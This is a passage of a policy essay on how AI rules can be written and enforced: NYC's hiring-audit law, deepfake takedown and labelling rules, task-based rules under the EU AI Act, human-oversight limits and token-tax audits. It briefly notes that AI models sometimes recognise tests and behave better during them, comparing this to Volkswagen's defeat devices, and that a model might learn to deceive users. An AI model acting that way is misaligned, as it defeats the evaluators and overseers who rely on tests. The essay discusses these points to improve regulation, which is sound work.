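Reed and colleagues compare the two for agentic AI, which chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts on them. A result duty seems to suit such systems because the regulator doesn't need to know why the software acted as it did. European data-protection law imposes this kind of duty. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The country's data-protection regulator rejected that defence, holding that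 an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for the results.

In practice, result duties are less strict than they look. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and many are more lenient with companies that followed it. They also expect companies to set up procedures for managing risk. Since no procedure can eliminate risk, regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues conclude that the duty in effect becomes a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

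Duties of care are harder to enforce when nobody can predict what a system will do, because the company can argue that a harmful action was unforeseeable, and courts have no settled idea of what a careful AI system would have done. Reed and colleagues also warn that these duties can reward ignorance, since a company that monitors its system closely collects evidence of problems it then has to fix, while one that barely looks can plead that it didn't know.

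A law could use each duty for a different purpose. The retailer could owe a fresh review to every applicant it wrongly rejected, however careful it had been, while the size of any fine depended on its precautions and on whether it reported the problem itself. For rare chatbot failures, the law could set a maximum rate, which is a result duty that allows for some bad luck. But a company could stay under that rate while ignoring a fault it knew about, so the law should also require it to correct the faults it finds.

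### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is close to the hiring rule above. It covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. Every year, an employer must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. The law requires employers to measure a tool's outputs but does not limit them. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

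Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a total of 19 audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. A retailer is probably covered if its recruiters never open applications below the cut-off. If they glance at every application and call the score one factor among many, the retailer can argue that it isn't covered. Outsiders can't tell which of these the retailer does.

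*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that the city's rules do not specify how auditors get access to the system, what evidence they collect or how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe building software at an audit firm to run the required tests. The problems they list include the impact ratio itself and the reliability of the data.

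In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

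The department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. This leaves the biggest gap in enforcement, because rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. Impact ratios are easy to calculate, but New York relied on employers to decide whether the law covered them and on applicants to notice when employers were wrong. A better law would require every employer above a certain size to declare whether it uses such a tool, and would fund random checks of the answers.

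### Removing deepfakes and labelling AI content

Rules on intimate deepfakes have a simpler test. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has given platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission can compare the times of the request and the removal without estimating an error rate. The law works only if the person shown learns of the image and reports it. The tight deadline also encourages platforms to remove lawful images without checking the claim.

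A rule that requires images to be removed may not cover the service that made them. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users may encounter content from other users. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, investigated the social network X under the Act over illegal AI-generated images. Reed and colleagues note that Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of its users seeing them, but had no power to investigate the standalone service of Grok, an AI chatbot, for creating them. To cover both, a drafter has to write separate duties for making images and for spreading them.

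China and the EU require labels on AI-generated content. China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of content and hidden labels in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Platforms must check for the hidden labels. The EU AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing more time to mark output from systems already on the market.

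An inspector can easily check whether a known AI service labels its output. But a missing label doesn't show that a person made the content, because a screenshot discards metadata and somebody who runs an open-weight model can turn labelling off. AI text is especially hard to identify. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, OpenAI has adopted two technologies for marking AI images, but chatbot text has no equivalent. Labels therefore help honest publishers show where their content came from, but do less to stop fraud.

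### Why a system can pass and still fail in use

If a car protects its passengers in a crash test at 50 km/h, regulators can use physics to predict that it will also do so in similar crashes at lower speeds. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that AI tests lack this kind of causal theory, which would explain why a system behaves as it does and let testers predict its behaviour in untested cases.

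They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. In the test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", as in "Can you help me build a bomb?", and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses whenever it detects "help" gets a perfect score, but it will answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". Real models have learned shortcuts like this. One tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a", and another described every sports picture as tennis.

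A random sample of a model's real answers supports an estimate for other answers from the same period and the same users, even if nobody knows why the model gives them. Doctors likewise use drugs that worked in trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no test, however large, can show how a model will behave in future. Their argument is much stronger when testers write the questions themselves, or when the public starts using the system in a new way.

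A company can also design its product to comply only when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test but turned them down on the road, where US regulators said in 2015 that nitrogen oxide emissions reached up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The scandal began with researchers at West Virginia University, who used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

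AI models sometimes recognise tests too, and may behave better during them than in ordinary use.

### Testing in live use

A regulator can test a service while the public uses it, much as it can test a car on a real road. The simplest method is to require the company to record its system's outputs and let the regulator draw a random sample later. The company can't prepare for the test, because it doesn't know which outputs the regulator will choose. The sample also reflects what people ask, so the 3/*n* calculation applies to actual use. For hiring, the retailer's records of scores and decisions would be enough.

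Chat records contain private conversations, so an auditor might have to work on the company's premises or use software that removes personal details. Regulators can also open ordinary accounts and ask questions as members of the public, as the comptroller's staff did when they phoned New York's hotline. This requires no access to other users' data and works even if the company keeps poor records, although the company may notice unusual activity on these accounts. A regulator that tests a model outside the live service also needs proof that customers get the same model.

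Live tests find problems only after release, so Yoo recommends using them alongside laboratory tests. The self-driving car standard he describes lists 23 properties that an inspector can verify directly and six that only real-world use can demonstrate. Reed and colleagues would give human reviewers real-time access to logs and possibly the power to suspend a system. For agents that make payments or send messages, this is better than checking a sample a month later.

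Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval for high-risk decisions, and clear warnings about possible failures for everything else. Human approval helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. Reed and colleagues warn that staff may come to rubber-stamp what the system suggests. A regulator could test for this by secretly inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

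### Free-speech limits in the United States

A US rule on text or images also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which restricts government limits on speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the Amendment probably protects text that people use a language model to create, although it doesn't give the model rights of its own. One of the main arguments for protection is that readers may have a right to AI text whether or not its source has any rights, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. The law professor Peter Salib, however, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Mark and Scher also doubt that having a listener is enough to turn words or sounds, such as a tree falling, into speech.

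Hiring rules face little difficulty here because rejecting an applicant is conduct, and the government can forbid discrimination even when the employer carries it out with words or scores. Rules on false information are more vulnerable. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to treat false statements as generally unprotected. It has since indicated that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote, but a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline has no such intent, and its developer probably doesn't either. A law that fined developers for each wrong answer would therefore invite a challenge, and it would be safer to punish deliberate deception or apply existing fraud and defamation law.

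In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content, in a case brought by a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. Laws on intimate images have a better chance of surviving a court challenge because they cover a narrower category and protect an identifiable person.

Mandatory disclosure can also raise a First Amendment problem because it compels companies to speak. Courts are generally more lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, which favours a short label such as "AI-generated". Yoo reports that Elon Musk's xAI has sued California over a law that makes developers describe their training data, arguing that the law compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets.

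Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before publication. Mark and Scher nevertheless think courts could uphold a licensing system for releasing dangerous models if it had proper procedural safeguards. Requiring officials to approve a chatbot's political answers in advance would be much harder to defend than penalizing a particular answer after a court had found it unlawful.

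## Writing a rule on which tasks an AI system may do

When a bad output is hard to define or catch, lawmakers can regulate the tasks an AI system does. Existing laws ban a use, attach conditions to it, reserve a decision for a person, or forbid everything except what a regulator has approved. If a retailer used AI to score job applicants, a ban would stop it from doing so. Conditions might let it continue if it tested the system and kept records. Reserving the decision would mean that a recruiter had to make every rejection, and a permit system would keep the software switched off until a regulator approved it.

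### Bans and conditions in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned a short list of uses since February 2025. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the banned uses include social scoring, manipulative techniques, crime prediction, facial-recognition databases built from scraped images, and emotion detection at work and in schools. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

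The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, added two bans that took effect on December 2, 2026. One covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material, and the other covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Because ordinary image generators can make both, the bans apply to more than systems intended for such material. A company also may not sell a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose, so making such an image by accident is not an offence. Developing the technical ability to make such material remains legal.

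The Act attaches conditions to a longer list of uses it calls high-risk. Annex III lists these uses under eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The employment uses include software that screens or ranks job applicants. The maker of such software must manage risks, document the data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer must tell applicants about the system and assign competent staff to oversee it.

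These duties were due to start in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027, and will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them later. A retailer that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties applying.

John deVadoss's proposal in *IEEE Spectrum* divides uses more finely, into five tiers:

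- **Open-ended consumer chat:** the company discloses that the user is talking to AI, publishes a use policy, takes reports of bad outputs and installs guardrails that stop a chat from moving into a riskier tier.
- **Low-risk help, such as drafting and summarising:** simple disclosure and basic care with data.
- **Decision support that affects individuals, such as hiring triage:** a written risk assessment, meaningful human oversight, and a record of the model's origins and tests.
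- **Safety-critical uses, such as clinical decision support:** testing for the specific use before deployment, continuous monitoring, incident reports and sometimes official authorisation.
- **Hazardous functions, such as faking a voice to defeat a security check:** only verified operators in licensed facilities, with a ban on tools whose main purpose is unlawful.

DeVadoss puts hiring in the middle tier, while the EU puts it in the strictest category short of a ban, so people who agree to regulate by risk can still disagree about how risky a task is. DeVadoss also puts summarising in a lower tier than hiring triage, so a company has a reason to describe its hiring tool as a summariser.

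### Reserved decisions and permits

An August 2025 Illinois law reserves therapy for licensed professionals. A therapist may use AI for notes and scheduling, but the AI may not conduct therapy with clients, and the therapist must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law doesn't cover every conversation that resembles therapy, since people may regularly discuss their depression with a companion chatbot sold as entertainment.

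California has applied a narrower rule to health insurers since January 2025. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that the patient does not medically need it. Software may still approve care, so the law slows down only the decisions that can hurt a patient. Letting software make only the approvals works less well in hiring, because a retailer with 200 jobs rejects some applicants by picking others, whereas approving one patient's scan does not deny anyone else's.

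California requires companies to get permission before they test or deploy self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and a company must specify the conditions in which its cars will operate. On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, without first having to win a lawsuit.

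*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. While the model is training, the regulator and the developer agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer then runs the experiments and argues that the results meet the requirements, and the regulator checks both. If the regulator is satisfied, it issues a "model deployment card" listing the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model, and all other deployment is illegal. A developer whose model fails a requirement can change the model or ask for a narrower use. For example, a model that only trusted employees will use might face fewer requirements on bias than one for the public.

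The proposal depends on having a reliable test for every requirement. Few requirements for a chatbot are as easy to test as many in aviation, such as the rule that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing.

### Lists of banned tasks and lists of allowed tasks

| | List of banned tasks | List of allowed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **A use nobody foresaw** | Legal until lawmakers add it | Illegal until a regulator approves it |
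| **Burden of proof** | The regulator must prove that the use is on the list | The company must prove that the use is safe enough |
| **Usual mistake** | A harmful use continues | A useful product arrives late or never |
| **Effect of new technology** | Gaps open in the list | Applications pile up, and old approvals no longer fit |

The EU's experience shows how a list of banned uses goes out of date. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed since at least 2019, but the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 did not ban them, and the EU needed another law to do so. The Act's list of high-risk uses is easier to update. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Commission must review that list every year and can add uses itself if they meet conditions in the Act.

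A list of allowed tasks needs a rule for what happens if the regulator does not answer in time. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 US law, passed after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked agency will let dangerous products through, but if it counts as refusal, the agency can block a product by doing nothing.

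Approval may also restrict the seller more than the user. American doctors can lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the regulator never considered. People could similarly use an approved general-purpose model for tasks that the regulator never considered, unless the law restricted users too.

Permits suit activities where a first failure could be catastrophic and few companies need approval. *Certified Safe* relies on there being only a few very large models. Hiring involves thousands of employers, and a regulator can often correct their mistakes, so bans and conditions suit it better.

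### Why general-purpose models strain task rules

Wang and Barocas note that the maker of older, single-purpose software often built it together with the customer, so both knew what it was for. The developer of a general-purpose model often does not know what it will be used for.

The EU AI Act regulates tasks through the "intended purpose" that a system's maker states in its manuals, contracts and advertising. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system marketed as useful for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service excluding hiring is not enough if the advertisements show recruiters using the product. Makers therefore have a strong reason to exclude hiring in every document they publish. If a retailer uses the system for hiring anyway, it has changed the intended purpose, and Article 25 can transfer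 the maker's duties to the retailer.

This makes somebody responsible, but it may be the company that understands the model least. The retailer cannot document training data it has never seen. Wang and Barocas add that once a customer has adapted a model, nobody can tell whether the original model or the changes caused the harm. US product-liability law depends on that kind of distinction to divide blame between the supplier of a part and the maker of the finished product.

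The developer often can't tell a lawful task from an unlawful one. A request to summarise a CV in 50 words might come from a recruiter making a shortlist or from an applicant shortening her own CV. Usage records sometimes show which it was, but the request alone does not.

Task rules would much better suit the kind of advanced AI that the researcher Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a collection of services that each do a bounded task with limited resources and time. A translation service, for example, would receive a text, return a translation and stop. Together the services could do anything a single general system could, including develop new services, without any one of them pursuing long-term goals of its own. A regulator could write a rule for each service.

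Companies instead built general-purpose models that do thousands of tasks. A deployer can still apply Drexler's idea by putting such a model inside a narrow product, such as one that accepts only a CV and returns only a list of past employers. But bounded tasks can add up to one that the law restricts. Three services could together rank job applicants, though none does so alone, if one extracts each applicant's years of experience, another compares them with the job description and a third sorts the results.

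### How "ranking" becomes "summarising"

Suppose the law allows employers to use AI to rank applicants only if a person reviews every rejection. The retailer now instructs its model to return a two-sentence summary of each applicant instead of a score. Each summary begins with "strong match", "possible match" or "limited match". The retailer says it no longer ranks anyone, but its recruiters open the strong matches first and fill all 200 jobs before they reach the rest.

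A definition by effect closes this gap:

> A system ranks applicants if its output materially influences which applicants a recruiter considers, or in what order, whatever the employer calls it.

The EU's draft guidelines take this approach. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a hiring tool can be high-risk because it influences who advances, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The Act exempts a "preparatory task", but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a specific recommendation or evaluation goes beyond preparation. "Limited match" is an evaluation. A summary that only listed past employers and dates might qualify for the exemption.

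A regulator can measure influence by having the retailer hide the labels for a random 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants while the software still records them. Suppose recruiters who see the labels interview 15% of the strong matches and 1% of the limited ones, while recruiters who don't see them interview 9% and 5%. The gap is 14 percentage points with the labels and 4 without them, so the labels are changing who gets an interview. If the gap stayed the same, the labels would only be predicting what recruiters would have done anyway. An employer with 40 applicants can't run this test reliably, so the law could presume influence whenever a recruiter sees an evaluation before deciding.

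### Whether the required person really decides

The retailer might accept the definition and comply by having a recruiter approve every rejection. How much that protects applicants depends on what the recruiter does.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account and said its software sped up payment for routine procedures. In Poland, job-centre staff could overrule an algorithm that decided what help unemployed people received, but did so in fewer than one case in 100.

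If people rarely overrule software, that doesn't prove they are failing to think, because accurate software needs few corrections. A hiring experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) provides better evidence. Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The jobs weren't real, but a busy recruiter has less time to question the advice and probably no more reason to do so.

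Some reviewers do catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores, which the staff were less likely to follow than the correct ones. The staff could compare a score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas a recruiter who sees only "limited match" has nothing to compare it with.

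Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. Green warned that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate. He proposed requiring an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

Careful review takes time. If 3,000 of the retailer's 10,000 applicants pass the cut-off, a recruiter has 7,000 rejections to check. That takes 233 hours, or almost six working weeks, at two minutes each, but less than six hours at three seconds each. A law that requires only that "a person reviews every rejection" permits either. A stricter law could make the recruiter read the CV and write down a view before seeing the score, but the retailer would then lose most of the time savings it bought the software for.

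### Whether task rules are lighter than rules on models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that task rules can be much heavier than rules on developers, since they apply to everyone who adopts AI. Supporters often present task rules as the lighter option because they leave developers alone. The paper's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. The bill's definition of a decision also covered small choices made on the way to a larger one. An employer might therefore have needed an assessment to draft a job description with a language model, or to advertise the job on social media, where an algorithm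 determines who sees it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such duties to move decisions about AI up to senior managers and discourage the experiments through which businesses find good uses for it.

The argument is strong against that bill but weaker against task rules in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the burden with a small business, although they say the bill exempted small businesses. There is also a case for regulating job advertising, because people who never see an advertisement can't apply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns employers that the EU presumes targeted job advertising and shift-scheduling algorithms to be high-risk.

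Guidance can also narrow a broad definition. In examples Mayer Brown gives from the EU's draft guidance, AI that writes a job description from skills a person has chosen can be exempt, but AI that decides which qualifications to require is high-risk. A tool that looks for discriminatory wording in an advertisement is not high-risk.

Much of the burden in HB 1709 came from the paperwork it required for a very wide range of uses. Texas later passed HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. It bans certain intentional misuses, including unlawful discrimination, and does not generally require private employers to write impact assessments. A law-abiding retailer therefore has little to do to comply, but applicants whom a system harms unintentionally get little protection.

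The EU's experience partly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the Act had imposed a heavier compliance burden than expected. They blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which better preparation might have avoided. But they also relaxed a requirement that every company that makes or uses AI ensure its staff understand the technology, partly because it burdened smaller businesses.

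Task rules that are each light can add up to a heavy burden. In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Leicht argues that each profession or campaign notices AI's effects on its own field and asks for its own restriction, while few people lobby for the benefits, which are spread across the economy. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also help a criminal, and a rule written for one use cannot balance that benefit against that harm. Leicht would rather regulate developers and their resources, and accepts that some preventable scams and crimes would follow. He estimates neither the benefits lost to task rules nor the harm from those scams and crimes, so his argument better supports reviewing task rules together than having none.

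Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection applies even to a task rule that costs nothing to follow. A model might learn during training to deceive its users, who would have little chance of noticing. The retailer could comply with every condition on hiring and still be deceived by the model.

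## Measuring how much an AI system is used, and for what

To enforce a rule on tasks, a regulator has to know what people use an AI system for. Other rules depend on how much people use it, such as the taxes on usage that US lawmakers are now considering. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on AI companies' revenue and a tax on tokens as separate options. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the money from a token tax on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes other proposals, including an excise tax on the energy that data centres use.

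A computer can count tokens without error, but the count only approximates what lawmakers care about. Whoever drafts the rule also has to decide what to count, and the regulated company usually keeps the record. These limits weaken the argument by supporters of output rules that outsiders can measure usage objectively.

### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | Who holds the record | What it stands in for | How it can mislead |
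|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Pieces of text the model reads and writes | Provider; sometimes the customer and cloud company | Amount of work done | Providers cut text up differently or leave tokens out |
| Requests | Calls to the model | Provider | Occasions of use | Customers combine many jobs in one call |
| Registered users | Accounts with some minimum activity | Whoever runs the app or service | People reached | One business account can serve thousands of people |
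| Computing hours | Time that chips spend running | Cloud company or owner of the chips | Scale of the operation | Better software does the same work in less time |
| Revenue | Sales | Provider's accounts | Economic value | Companies bundle AI with other products or book income abroad |
| Share of work by task | Conversations sorted into categories | Provider | What people use AI for | Results depend on the categories and the sorting software |

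A retailer that scores 10,000 job applicants with a language model could put 50 CVs in each request instead of one. Its request count would fall from 10,000 to 200, although the model would process the same number of CVs.

Computing hours have a similar weakness. Irwin and colleagues imagine a developer that improves its model to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations. A tax on calculations would fall by half, even though the customer gets the same work. Revenue is easier to audit because companies already keep accounts, but a company that includes AI in an office-software subscription can argue that customers pay mostly for the other software.

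### What a usage record contains

Large AI providers return a usage record with each reply. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) lists the fields in Anthropic's record. The table shows these fields with invented numbers for one of the retailer's applicants.

| Field | What it counts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `input_tokens` | New text the model reads, here the CV | 900 |
| `cache_read_input_tokens` | Stored text the model reuses, here the job description and instructions | 600 |
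| `cache_creation_input_tokens` | Text the system stores for later requests | 0 |
| `output_tokens` | Everything the model writes | 240 |
| `thinking_tokens` | The part of the output in which the model works towards its answer | 200 |

The score and its one-line reason take up only 40 tokens. The count for this applicant would be 40 tokens under a law that covers only visible output, 240 under one that covers all output, and 1,740 under one that covers every token. For 10,000 applicants, the totals would be 400,000, 2.4 million and 17.4 million. All three totals are exact, so if a statute refers only to "tokens used", two parties could correctly report totals that differ by a factor of more than 40.

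These fields don't show that the text was a CV. The provider can link the record to the retailer's account and may also store the text, but often not for long. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers choose to have no data retained. Google's standard period is 90 days. An auditor who came once a year might find complete billing totals but few of the conversations behind them. For hiring, the law could fill this gap by requiring the retailer to keep its own records.

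### One text, two token counts

Developers use different tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) show two ways to cut up the phrase "Tangier, Morocco". Company A's tokenizer might have a single token for "Morocco", while company B's might split it into three.

| | Company A | Company B |
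|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Tang / ier / , / Morocco | Tang / ier / , / Mor / oc / co |
| Tokens | 4 | 6 |
| Levy on a year's text at $1 per million tokens | $1 million on 1 trillion tokens | $1.5 million on 1.5 trillion tokens |

The last row assumes that both companies process the same text all year and that the ratio of four to six holds. Token counts for ordinary prose would probably differ by less, but any difference means that one company pays more tax for the same service. Company B could reduce its tax by adding whole words to its tokenizer, without serving fewer customers.

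Irwin and colleagues don't mind this, because they expect more efficient tokenizers to save energy. They worry more that a flat levy would fall unevenly on speakers of different languages, since the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. They propose separate rates for different model families and languages.

The paper's proposed tax is a percentage of the bill, so a 10% rate adds 10 cents to a $1 charge. This can solve the problem of tokenizers splitting the same text into different numbers of tokens. If company B's tokenizer produces 50% more tokens than company A's, but B charges a third less per token, their customers pay the same price and the same tax for the same text. But a percentage tax is a tax on sales, so it raises less from the same amount of use when companies cut their prices. This undermines one of the paper's arguments for taxing tokens rather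 than calculations, which is that the tax stays the same when a model becomes more efficient. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but it is true of a percentage tax only if the company doesn't pass the savings on to customers.

Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, exempting AI that businesses use to make or sell something else. The retailer's 17.4 million tokens would presumably be exempt, while the same number used by people chatting at home would be taxed. To calculate the tax, the provider would need to know who each customer was and why they were using the model.

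### Counting users under the EU AI Act

The EU uses the number of users to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a status that brings extra duties for the developer. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can give a model this status if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with "high impact capabilities". Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including:

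- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once 10,000 or more registered business users in the EU have had the model "made available" to them;
- the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

A model that reaches 10,000 business users meets only one of the criteria, and the Commission still has to decide on the model as a whole. The wording also does not make clear whether a business counts as a user if it has access to the model but never uses it.

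*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a more exact count. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A provider would report how many registered users sent a given model more than a set number of requests in a month. The study suggests setting that number above one, to exclude people who try a model only once. For services that don't require registration, the provider would count internet addresses, which is less accurate because one person may use several.

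Business customers are harder to count. Many connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), so a single API account may serve a chatbot with a million users. Röttger and colleagues propose that the chatbot's operator also report how many users it has. This would count some people or accounts twice, for instance when someone uses the same model through two services. Röttger and colleagues expect the double counting to be negligible, but they have no data to show it.

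Regulators can't easily get these numbers from anyone but the providers. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, search volume and news coverage because these measure how well known a model is, not how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys don't work well because people may know that they use ChatGPT but not which model and version produced the answer. Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers, while a model's reach might start to affect its legal status at millions of users.

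Röttger and colleagues' definition suits the harm they have in mind, a biased chatbot gradually changing what millions of people believe, but it is a poor guide to harm from automated decisions. The retailer would count as one API user, and its 10,000 applicants wouldn't count because they never interact with the model. Röttger and colleagues exclude such people deliberately, since including everyone who encounters AI output would cover practically every internet user, but a rule on hiring should count applicants.

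If the law counted users separately for each dated version of a model, a developer could also stay below the threshold by releasing updates often and spreading its users over several versions.

### Three ways to audit a token count

A company that pays tax on tokens has a reason to report too few. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the reports, because many models run on their computers. The audit has up to three stages, and an auditor moves to the next stage only if the current one fails.

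1. **Outside token audit.** The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own logs. Cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it is for training or inference, but they would also have to start recording tokens.

2. **Norm-based estimate.** If the auditor can't verify the count, the developer pays tax on the average number of tokens for that type of model. Norway uses a similar method against tax evasion.

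3. **White-box audit.** The developer gives an outside auditor information about how the model generated its replies, so the auditor can confirm the count directly.

At the first stage, a developer could hide reasoning tokens, secretly run a cheaper model than the one it reports, or split the text into tokens in a way that lowers the count. The cloud company may not be independent of the developer, since some companies, such as Google, both develop models and sell cloud computing. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to such a company, but it would then be checking itself.

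Estimating usage from a norm can benefit companies that underreport. If the norm is 750 tokens per request, the retailer's 10,000 requests would count as 7.5 million tokens, although the true figure is 17.4 million. Unless the law added a penalty, a provider with many customers like this would pay less by reporting an implausibly low number and accepting the estimate. The auditor also still has to establish which model ran.

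Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are unsolved problems and that white-box audits "would be required" for now. They still rate the token tax "High" for auditability, the same as corporation tax, which seems too generous. They also acknowledge that intellectual-property concerns make white-box audits hard to put into law. On the evidence so far, a regulator with reason to distrust a company's token counts still has to look inside the company.

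None of the stages works well if a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the company buys no tokens and no cloud company sees its traffic. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but present both as topics for research.

### Detecting inflated token counts

Artola Velasco and colleagues have a working test for a narrower kind of cheating, in which a provider overcharges by claiming that a reply contained more tokens than it did. For example, a provider could bill "Tangier, Morocco" as six tokens when its model had generated four, and the customer would see the same words either way.

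The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts and records the text and token count of each reply. A model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens, so the auditor uses the model's probabilities for each next token to estimate how many tokens it would use for that text on average. The evidence from reply *i* is

*Eᵢ* = reported tokens − estimated tokens.

The auditor keeps a running score *M*, which starts at 1 and changes after each reply:

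*Mᵢ* = *Mᵢ₋₁* × (1 + *λEᵢ*).

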